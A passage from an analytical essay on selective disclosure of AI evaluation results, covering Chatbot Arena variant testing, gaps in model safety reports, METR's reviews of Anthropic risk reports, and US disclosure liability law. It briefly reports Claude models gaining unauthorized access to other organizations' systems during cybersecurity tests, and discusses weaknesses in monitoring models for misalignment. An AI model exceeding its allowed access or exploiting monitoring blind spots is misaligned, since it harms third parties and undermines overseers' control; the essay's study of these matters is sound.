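Even if all 27 entries were equally good, their measured scores would differ, because each depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. If the errors follow a normal distribution, any one entry has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high. The chance that none of the 27 does is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one does is about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true score they share.

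A reader who knew that there were 27 entries could subtract those two standard deviations from the published score. By the reasoning of Di Tillio and colleagues, she would then learn more from that score than from a single random entry, because the errors are normally distributed. Visitors to Chatbot Arena didn't know that the score needed this correction.

The size of two standard deviations in points depends on the noise. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high.

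They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong performers in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Noise alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so one version probably suited the Arena's voters better.

The paper's headline estimate is less reliable. It comes from a simulation, for which the paper reports two incompatible results. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain in the same simulation. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points among variants, and the second implies about 27. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private entries, so they couldn't measure Meta's gain or confirm that it released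 its highest-scoring variant.

### The operator's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, unrelated to anything measured on the site. It estimates the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that this effect disappears as new visitors vote on the released model.

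Both claims are plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical entries should score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. New votes don't favor the entry that was lucky before, so if the score weights each vote equally, 3,000 new ones would cut an 11-point error to about 5.5.

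But most private entries are not identical. Suppose the true strengths of a provider's 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting adds noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. The winner will score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect voters' actual preference for this variant, and about 4 are luck that will disappear with new votes.

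LMArena regards the lasting part as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. Singh and colleagues regard it as a distortion, because a provider whose models are weaker on average can outrank one that entered only a single model. They also worry that providers learn to please the Arena's voters without making better models in general. The two views partly concern different uses of the score, which may be a fair guide to the model a provider released but a poor guide to which provider builds better models.

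LMArena also denies that it favored anyone. It cites its March 2024 policy on unreleased models and maintains that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. According to LMArena, Cohere, where most of the paper's authors worked, had nine unreleased models tested in early 2025. Singh and colleagues infer from the uneven numbers that only some providers knew about the option. The numbers alone can't show whether that is true, but LMArena has promised to state explicitly in future that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier policy hadn't made this clear.

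The paper shows that some providers tested many variants that the public couldn't see and could choose among them. The reply shows that luck alone probably added far less than 100 points. Neither the paper nor the reply shows how much Meta gained.

LMArena has since planned to label a released model's score "provisional" if the provider tested more than 10 models in parallel before the release. The label will stay until 2,000 new votes have come in. It won't give the exact number of entries, *N*, but readers who see it will know that *N* was more than 10.

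### What release documents leave out

Researchers could count Meta's entries because the Arena is a shared site whose contests anyone can watch. Safety tests take place inside the company, so outsiders can usually only compare what a developer has published with what they think it should have published.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three model reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. STREAM lists what a report should include, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the scores of human experts. The three reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two of the researchers judged most tests independently before the group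 settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. For the test each covered best, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. All three reports missed the same seven criteria, including giving full details of elicitation and specifying what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues applied a standard that didn't exist when the companies wrote these reports, so the gaps don't show that the companies broke a commitment.

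OpenAI's report on o3 shows how much a missing detail can matter. It gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, the same score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers used a harder format, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. But the test's makers published their recommendation of the harder format only after the o3 report came out, so the difference is not evidence that OpenAI chose the format because of the result it gave.

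The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so that comparison favors the model. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved on earlier ones, but not that it might match human experts.

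A standard like STREAM makes some omissions visible, because a reader with the checklist knows what to look for. The checklist also covers how many runs the developer made and what happened under other testing conditions, which would reveal part of *N*. But it applies only to the tests that appear in a report, so a developer could meet every criterion for five tests and not mention a sixth.

The gaps are wider for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software on a user's behalf. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them and no outside testing for 23. Four agents had their own system cards. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents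 that the Index rated highly autonomous. Many developers had published documents about the underlying language model, but tests of the model alone can miss risks created by an agent's tools and memory.

Developers disclosed much more about what their agents could do than about their safety. Leon Staufer, who led the Index, suggested that this imbalance is a weak form of "safety washing". The theory predicts the imbalance when a sender holds favorable evidence about capability and unfavorable evidence about safety, but it could also arise because a developer tested capability thoroughly and safety hardly at all. Buyers in Dye's model face the same ambiguity when a manager says nothing about a fact he might never have learned. The developers of those 25 agents probably include some with bad safety results and some with no safety results, and readers can't tell from the Index which are which.

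*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), a study of the benchmarks that developers advertise, has the same limit. It catalogued 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The paper concludes that developers use these benchmarks more to position their products than to measure them in a standard way.

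The lists would look like this if developers ran many benchmarks and promoted the ones on which they did best, but also if models were good at different things, or if developers dropped old benchmarks once every model scored near the maximum. Telling these explanations apart would require the scores that developers obtained but didn't highlight, and the catalogue contains only the highlighted ones.

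### Results without an argument

Developers sometimes publish results that look bad for them. Stein-Perlman mainly complains that they then conclude the risk is acceptable without explaining why. In OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three tests and scored near the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI described its models as close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it didn't explain why it concluded that they couldn't yet do so. Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what crossing them would mean.

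A sender in the standard models would have left out such results. These developers seem to have relied on readers not knowing how to interpret them, or perhaps had good reasons they never wrote down. If a developer doesn't announce beforehand which score would worry it, it can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

One of Stein-Perlman's examples comes closer to selective disclosure. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it reported that models had become too good at one set of biology tests for those tests to rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it used the tests again and noted that its models were below the threshold, but didn't repeat the warning. Every statement in the second report could be true, but a reader who hadn't seen the first would take the result as stronger evidence of safety than Anthropic had recently thought it was.

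### Two versions of the same risk report

Only someone who has seen both what a developer published and at least some of what it held back can show that it selected its evidence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, has been in this position several times with Anthropic, which publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) omits parts of a private version that METR could read.

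In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might act against human intentions with catastrophic results. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

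A reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if everything in the report was accurate. This is better evidence of a slanted omission than any count of empty headings, because the reviewers saw the missing material and it made their view less favorable.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a security specialist's point of view, Anthropic left the examples out to keep weaknesses in its monitoring from reaching search engines and future models' training data. This makes sense, because an attacker could exploit a published list of blind spots, and so could a model that had learned the list in training.

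It is unclear whether the examples were withheld for security or to make the company look good, because either motive would lead a company to withhold the same ones. The motives differ more in what they would lead a company to say in the summary. Security might require a company to hide how its monitoring fails, but it rarely requires hiding that the monitoring is weaker than it looks. Jurkovic and colleagues published that judgment without revealing the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, and it made no redactions. A company intent on hiding the weakness would probably have used that right.

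If a developer can veto a review, the reviews that readers see are also a selection from a pool of unknown size. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's private report, so they saw more than the public did, but only what Anthropic chose to include.

In November, METR had broader access for two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

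Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

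The public wording was true of the central estimate, but a trusting reader might have imagined a speed-up of 1.5. Grossman's buyers, who take a promise of at least six apples to mean exactly six, would have reasoned that a company with an estimate of 1.5 had every reason to say so. They would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" as just short of 2, which was correct. This works here because everyone could tell that Anthropic had some estimate of the speed-up.

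METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated reason was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason could easily apply to details about how the company uses AI in research. It is harder to see how it applies to a redacted sentence admitting that the speed-up might exceed 2, since a competitor would learn little from it. The redactions also removed Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high, so not all of them favored the company.

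Under the terms of this assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers couldn't see the redacted evidence, but they knew that some was missing and roughly what kind. METR also stresses that much of the evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so the full set might not have given readers a clear answer.

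METR's other reviews are less troubling on this point. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that are not in the public version. It concluded in its summary that the evidence was generally represented clearly. METR also states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

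Evidence can be poor for reasons other than selection. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. The miscount favored Anthropic, but it could well have been accidental. METR thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much anyway. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

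### Where the theory fits badly

The standard models assume that a sender can withhold results but can't forge them. Anyone can check a diamond's weight, but outsiders usually can't repeat a safety test on an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, using questions that the developer keeps secret. They have to trust the figures the developer publishes, and they also don't know what it left out. METR's access to private documents helps more with finding omissions than with checking figures, because in some reviews METR also relied on the developer's own account.

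Many claims about safety are also too vague to count as verifiable evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. They report scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If it has, the scores could be misleading even if they are accurate and the company has published all of them.

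A developer also sometimes wants different readers to believe different things. A high score on a hacking test worries a regulator but impresses a customer who wants help finding software flaws. Both read the same system card, so the developer may not know which result is favorable. The theory fits better when every reader would draw the same conclusion, as with a leaderboard score or a failure of monitoring.

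Developers also publish findings they weren't required to reveal. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it "ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off", as The Next Web's headline put it. It also had a version of Claude search internal documents and messages for anything the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too heavily. The review took 24 minutes, and Claude began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company for alarming disclosures it didn't have to make, presuming that it isn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

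A reader of the report can't check that presumption. A biased sender has its own reasons to admit some bad news, as Dziuda's advisers do. Still, these admissions were damaging, and a company that cared only about appearances could have made less damaging ones.

Developers sometimes leave out unfavorable results because they haven't found them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts so that it could disclose quickly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

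Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases as serious. In models of selective disclosure, the sender knows every result it holds, and a skeptical receiver who noticed the missing incident would conclude that the sender was hiding it. But Anthropic had the transcript for months without knowing what was in it, and it found the incident because it had to hand its records to somebody else.

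## Liability for statements that are true but selective

Milgrom's argument implied that a law against lying was enough, because skeptical buyers would protect themselves against silence. But a sender that can pick three true results out of sixty does not need to lie. The law can hold it liable only if courts also punish true statements that mislead. US securities law, which governs what companies tell investors, has fairly detailed rules on when a true statement is misleading, and two state laws on AI now prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

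### One set of results, three kinds of statement

Suppose a developer runs the easy safety test from earlier sections sixty times on one system, which passes 24 times, the 40% rate expected of an unsafe system. If the developer writes that it ran the test three times and the system passed each time, it has made a false statement. If it writes only that the system passed the test three times, it has told a half-truth. The statement is true, but a reader who assumes the test was run only three times will put the chance of safety at 0.89. If the developer never mentions the test or the risk it measures, it has made a pure omission.

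In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information, while a pure omission is silence in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake makes a pure omission, and one who tells them he had dessert tells a half-truth. The Court also repeated a standard contract-law example of a half-truth, in which a seller mentions two new roads that may run near a property but not a third that might cut through it.

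A selective sender can easily avoid making false statements, so its legal risk depends mostly on how courts distinguish half-truths from pure omissions.

### Three Supreme Court cases

Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy called Zicam and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. Investors sued because the company hadn't disclosed the reports, and Matrixx replied that there were too few to be statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance a bright-line test of whether an omitted fact is material. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information.

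The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) lists other facts that the Court considered alongside the reports. Nine people had brought four lawsuits over Zicam, the company's most important product, and two researchers had presented evidence of a causal link at a national medical conference. Matrixx had also issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, although it had never studied the question. Morgan Lewis's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* quotes the Court as giving this press release the most weight, and adds that companies still don't have to disclose every adverse report.

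A developer's favorable conclusions are often opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead by omission, because it may imply something about how the speaker reached it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors would expect it to have consulted a lawyer and not to be ignoring its lawyers' contrary advice.

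The company doesn't have to disclose every contrary fact. In the Court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it. Leaving out the doubt isn't misleading, even if the junior lawyer was right. By analogy, a developer that calls the risk low could probably leave out one odd failure among sixty runs, but leaving out 36 failures would be much harder to defend.

*Macquarie* concerned a company that stored heavy fuel oil for its customers. In 2016, an international body adopted a limit on sulfur in ships' fuel that was far below the level in this oil. The company didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents, and its share price fell about 41% in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage. Investors argued that a regulation called Item 303 had required it to disclose such known trends. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a breach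 of Item 303 isn't enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against securities fraud. The omission must make one of the company's statements misleading.

The investors had argued that silence about such trends implies there are none, because reasonable investors know that companies must report them. This resembles the unraveling argument, except that these investors would take silence as good news. The Court rejected the investors' argument because the rule refers to "statements made", and silence isn't a statement. It contrasted the rule with Section 11 of the Securities Act, which creates liability for omitting legally required facts from the registration statement a company files before selling shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also enforce Item 303 itself.

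Companies can therefore reduce their legal exposure by saying less. Pink Sheet's *Adverse Events Disclosures May Increase After Supreme Court Ruling Against Matrixx* said in 2011 that how much a company has to disclose about a problem depends partly on how much it has told the market about the subject. A developer that never mentions a test is safer under Rule 10b-5(b) than one that reports three passes, although its readers learn even less.

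### When withholding still pays

Let *G* be what the sender gains by withholding a bad result, *p* the probability that somebody discovers the result and proves the case, and *L* what the sender then loses. A sender that cares only about money withholds if

*G* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose that publishing a bad result would cost a developer $5 million in delayed sales. If the developer withholds it, there is a 20% chance that the result comes to light, and then a 50% chance that a court finds the developer liable, so *p* is 0.1. A $20 million penalty has an expected cost of $2 million, which is less than $5 million, so the developer withholds the result. The penalty would have to be more than $50 million to deter the developer. *L* can include damages and lost customers as well as fines, so it may be much larger than the fine.

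*G* isn't fixed either. It rises as a law deters more withholding, because readers then trust silence more. In Dye's model, a seller who knows his product's quality with probability 0.5 hides any quality below 0.41 if there is no penalty. An expected penalty of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 0.23. Buyers then have less reason to distrust silent sellers, so the price of a product whose seller stays silent rises from 0.41 to 0.43. The expected penalty has to reach 0.5 to stop all withholding.

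### Why many results weaken deterrence

A court may consider a single hidden result too minor to be material. Suppose a developer's published results put the chance of safety at 0.90, and each hidden failure lowers the odds of safety by a tenth. One failure lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.89, a drop hardly anyone would call significant, but twenty independent failures lower it to 0.52.

The "total mix" test allows a court to consider the twenty failures together, as the justices did with the complaints, lawsuits and research about Zicam. But the court can consider only the failures that have come to light. If each failure has an independent 5% chance of coming to light, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, but only a 0.3% chance that five or more do. Even if five did, the chance of safety would fall only to 0.84.

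The failures probably wouldn't surface independently, because developers usually keep results in shared logs, and one employee or court order could expose all of them. The probability of discovery therefore depends more on whether records exist and who can see them than on the number of failures.

Investors can't sue merely because they suspect that better records would show something. Under *Omnicare*, they must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge whose omission made its opinion misleading, which the Supreme Court called "no small task for an investor". An investor knows to ask about a missing score on a well-known test, but can't describe in a complaint a run that nobody outside the company has heard of.

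The number of runs may be easier for a plaintiff to use than the results themselves. Suppose a developer ran a test sixty times and reported three passes. The number of runs is a single fact about the developer's inquiry, and a reader who knew it would interpret the three passes very differently. A plaintiff who learned that number might have a good argument without proving how each run turned out.

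### How a court should read the evidence it sees

If a case goes to trial, the developer again chooses what to show, this time to a jury. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, distinguish two signals in a piece of evidence. The face-value signal comes from the existence of the evidence, and the litigant-type signal comes from the decision to show it, which may reveal something about what the litigant privately knows.

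In their example, a man accused of robbing a store at 10:00 p.m. has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have driven to the store in time, but innocent defendants are more likely to have such a video. Suppose 60% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones have one, and the jury starts at even odds. If every defendant with a video shows it, the jury should put the chance of innocence at 60%.

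Suppose the jury believes that innocent defendants with a video show it 90% of the time and guilty ones 30% of the time. The same video then raises its estimate of the probability of innocence to 0.82. If the jury believes the reverse, the estimate falls to 0.33. An innocent defendant who expects a suspicious jury might withhold the video, while a guilty one who expects a trusting jury shows it. If the jury is trusting, its estimate will then be 0.82 when it should be 0.33.

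The jury and the defendants in this story are rational but have guessed wrong about one another, which the equilibrium models in earlier sections rule out. Bull and Watson judge rules of evidence by the worst outcome such mistakes could produce. By this standard, a court should exclude evidence when its face-value signal is weak compared with what the decision to show it might reveal. The standard is cautious, since it can exclude evidence that would usually help.

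Three selected passes are risky evidence by this standard, because the developer knows far more about its system than the passes reveal. Requiring the developer to disclose the other runs may be a better remedy than excluding the passes. Bull and Watson find that, under certain conditions, a court should admit several documents only as a bundle, which here would mean showing the jury all sixty runs or none.

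A bundle would also protect developers of safe systems from selective plaintiffs. A safe system still fails the easy test about 12 times in 60. A plaintiff who obtained the developer's records could show the jury only three of those failures, which, taken at face value, would imply a 0.04 chance that the system is safe.

The jury can take evidence at face value if it is sure to see that evidence whenever the evidence exists. Bull and Watson's model includes a probability that the document is disclosed regardless of what the litigant wants, for instance because the judge learns of it and orders disclosure. This probability may be close to zero for an unrecorded or unknown test run.

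### Liability as a reason not to test

Punishing companies for concealing bad results may lead them to test less, for the same reason that a disclosure law can reduce testing in Henry's model. In their 1985 article *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite had already made this argument about sellers who can secretly test a product.

The argument assumes that the developer is free not to test and that the law punishes only the concealment of known results. Under strict liability, however, a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, even if it didn't know of the danger. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares the two disclosure rules under different kinds of liability. When companies aren't liable for harm, or are liable only if negligent, they learn more about risks if they may keep bad results to themselves.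 This can make voluntary disclosure better overall, even though consumers see less of what companies know. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules work equally well. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so strict liability gives AI developers a weaker reason to investigate the largest risks.

Another premise is that readers won't hold ignorance against the developer. This fails if a regulator refuses every untested system.

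The argument also depends on the results being worth little to the developer except as publicity. The easy test costs 0.05, and a system of unknown safety fails it 40% of the time. If each failure let the developer fix a problem that would otherwise cost it more than 0.125, the test would pay for itself even if the developer had to publish every result.

Finally, a fall in testing is harmful only if the lost tests were worth their cost. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell found that sellers who can hide bad news have too strong an incentive to look for good news, so some of the testing that a disclosure law discourages is wasteful. This is less reassuring for tests of dangerous abilities, where a single result can reveal a risk to people who never bought the product.

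Securities law already limits how much a company can benefit from ignorance if it talks about safety. Matrixx was sued partly for implying that studies existed when it had done none, and *Omnicare* suggests that an opinion can mislead if the speaker never made the inquiry that a reasonable investor would expect. A developer that hasn't investigated a risk is therefore best protected if it also says nothing about that risk.

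The usual reply is to make testing compulsory. In the easy-test example, the developer will test if the expected penalty for not testing is above 0.05. If developers reliably comply, readers will know that a silent developer has tested. They will then treat silence as a failure, so a developer that failed gains nothing by staying silent. Compulsory testing restores the conditions for unraveling, but only for a test that everyone knows about. It doesn't stop a developer from running the required test ten times and reporting the best run, so registers and audits have to be designed to address that.

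### The California and New York laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier AI developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

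The narrow definition of catastrophic risk requires that a single incident threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system that escapes control or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A developer that shows only its best scores for coding or factual accuracy doesn't break this provision. The provision is more likely to cover selective results from a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

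The ban exempts a statement that was both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless developer isn't protected. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers added this exception by amendment and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. It is now $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers face it, although the ban also covers smaller ones.

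The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies California's ban and its exception almost word for word. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and expressly gives private parties no right to sue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendments in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

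| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Covered | Covered | Covered if about catastrophic risk or the safety framework |
| Half-truth | Covered | Covered | Probably covered as "misleading" |
| Pure omission | Not covered | Covered if the law required the fact | Not covered by the ban on misleading statements |
| Honest mistake by the company | Not enough for liability | Can create liability | Exempt if also reasonable |
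| Who can sue | Investors and the SEC | Buyers of the securities | The state attorney general |

Both state laws also require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so publishing nothing about them would be a separate violation. But developers still have plenty of room to choose which results a summary includes.

The maximum fines are small compared with what a developer might gain by withholding a result. In the example where publishing a bad result costs $5 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer even if discovery and conviction were certain. If *p* is 0.1, the fine deters only a developer that gains less than $100,000 by withholding. The total fine could be higher if each misleading sentence counted as a separate violation. A public finding that a developer misled people about catastrophic risk might also cost it more than the fine.

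SB 53 does more to raise the probability of discovery. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and these employees would often know about unreported runs. A developer that redacts a required document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years. However, this rule doesn't require the developer to keep a record of a failed run that never appeared in the document, because leaving it out isn't a redaction.

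No court appears to have interpreted either state's ban as of early December 2026, and New York's law isn't yet in force. It is unclear whether courts will judge hidden results one at a time or together. System cards have both expert and ordinary readers, and it is also unclear whose understanding will decide whether a statement is misleading. The exception may or may not protect an engineer who reran a test after each bad score and sincerely believed that the last, better score was correct. Courts may borrow from securities law, but in *Macquarie* the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth. It remains unclear whether reporting only three true passes out of sixty runs would be a half-truth.

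## Registers, required tests and outside audits

A court can punish a half-truth only after someone finds the runs that the developer left out. Registers, required tests and audits act earlier, by changing which results a developer can choose from or how much readers know about the choice.

### Four things a rule can change

A rule can raise *K* by making room for more results, lower *N* by naming the tests that count, or make *N* known, usually through a register. It can also let an outsider inspect all the results.

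The easy safety test allows a comparison. Suppose again that a developer has run it either once or ten times, with equal probability, that only the developer knows which, and that it can show one result. The table gives the informativeness of what it shows under different rules, if everyone reasons correctly:

| Rule | Informativeness | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | |
| Readers learn how many runs there were | 0.29 | The developer leaves runs off the register, or tests less |
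| The developer reports one run named in advance | 0.41 | It practices in private first |
| The developer may show up to ten results | 0.51 | It shows one pass and hides nine other runs |
| Up to ten results, and readers learn the number of runs | 0.68 | As for the register, and readers may not absorb it all |
| An outsider reports the whole pool | 0.68 | The developer decides what the outsider sees |

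Telling readers how many results a sender holds (*N*) adds little by itself, because one pass picked from ten results is still nearly worthless as evidence and readers have nothing else to judge by.

Readers learn more when developers can show more results, though not as much as they could. A developer with six or more passes out of ten shows them all. A developer with one to five passes does better to show only one, so that it looks like a developer that ran the test once. A single pass then lowers the reader's belief in safety from 0.50 to 0.40, which is unfair to developers that ran only one test. If readers also know the number of runs, developers can no longer pass off ten runs as one, and readers count any unreported run as a failure. The unraveling argument then works again, and readers learn as much as they would from a complete inspection.

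Requiring senders to fill the space they already have does much less, as the simulation based on the urn experiment showed. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the figure of 0.51, because receivers learned no more from three balls than from one when the sender had fifty to choose from.

Naming the test in advance works only if the developer can't secretly run it many times and report the best run. With ten secret runs, informativeness falls from 0.41 to 0.06. Naming a single test can also be too strict, since on the hard test readers learned most when the developer could pick from four results. If a regulator could cap the number of runs, a developer could prove that it was hiding nothing by showing as many results as the cap allows, as in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. But it is hard to cap the tests that a company runs on its own computers.

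### What the antidepressant trials showed

Medicine has the best measurements of selective disclosure because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees trials that doctors may never hear of. A company seeking approval for a new drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or change its main measure of success without the FDA knowing.

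*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal literature. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. The FDA had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and only 3 were reported as negative or questionable.

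A doctor who read every published report would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. In the FDA's files, only 51% of trials were positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of these differences came from companies not submitting failed trials and how much from journals declining to publish them.

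The US public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004, a committee of medical journal editors announced that researchers would have to register a trial in advance to get it published. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required some results to be reported. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

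Half of the 30 trials of newer drugs were positive. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, the follow-up counted 4 accurate reports among 37 negative trials, or 11%, where the first study had counted 3 among 36. The FDA's data put the newer drugs' benefit at 0.24, and journals still overstated it by 0.05. For the older drugs, they overstated a benefit of 0.31 by 0.10. The overstatement therefore fell from about a third of the FDA's figure to about a fifth. It disappeared for the newer drugs when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

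Their list of trials gives registry numbers for eight of the newer negative trials, all of which were published in journals. Only one of the other seven, which have no registry number listed, was published. This is what one would expect if registration makes it hard to leave a trial unpublished. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a single sponsor's decisions could account for most of the pattern.

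Registration also didn't guarantee an honest report. Two of the eight registered trials appeared only in a joint paper that presented a positive result, although neither had succeeded on its main measure. The paper used a different method of handling dropouts, which made the combined result statistically significant, and it put the separate failures on the fifth page of the results.

### Before and after registration

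A register can also fix what counts as success by having researchers name one main outcome in advance. Otherwise, a researcher who measures blood pressure, heart attacks, strokes and deaths can decide afterwards which one the trial was about, and so has several chances to find a benefit.

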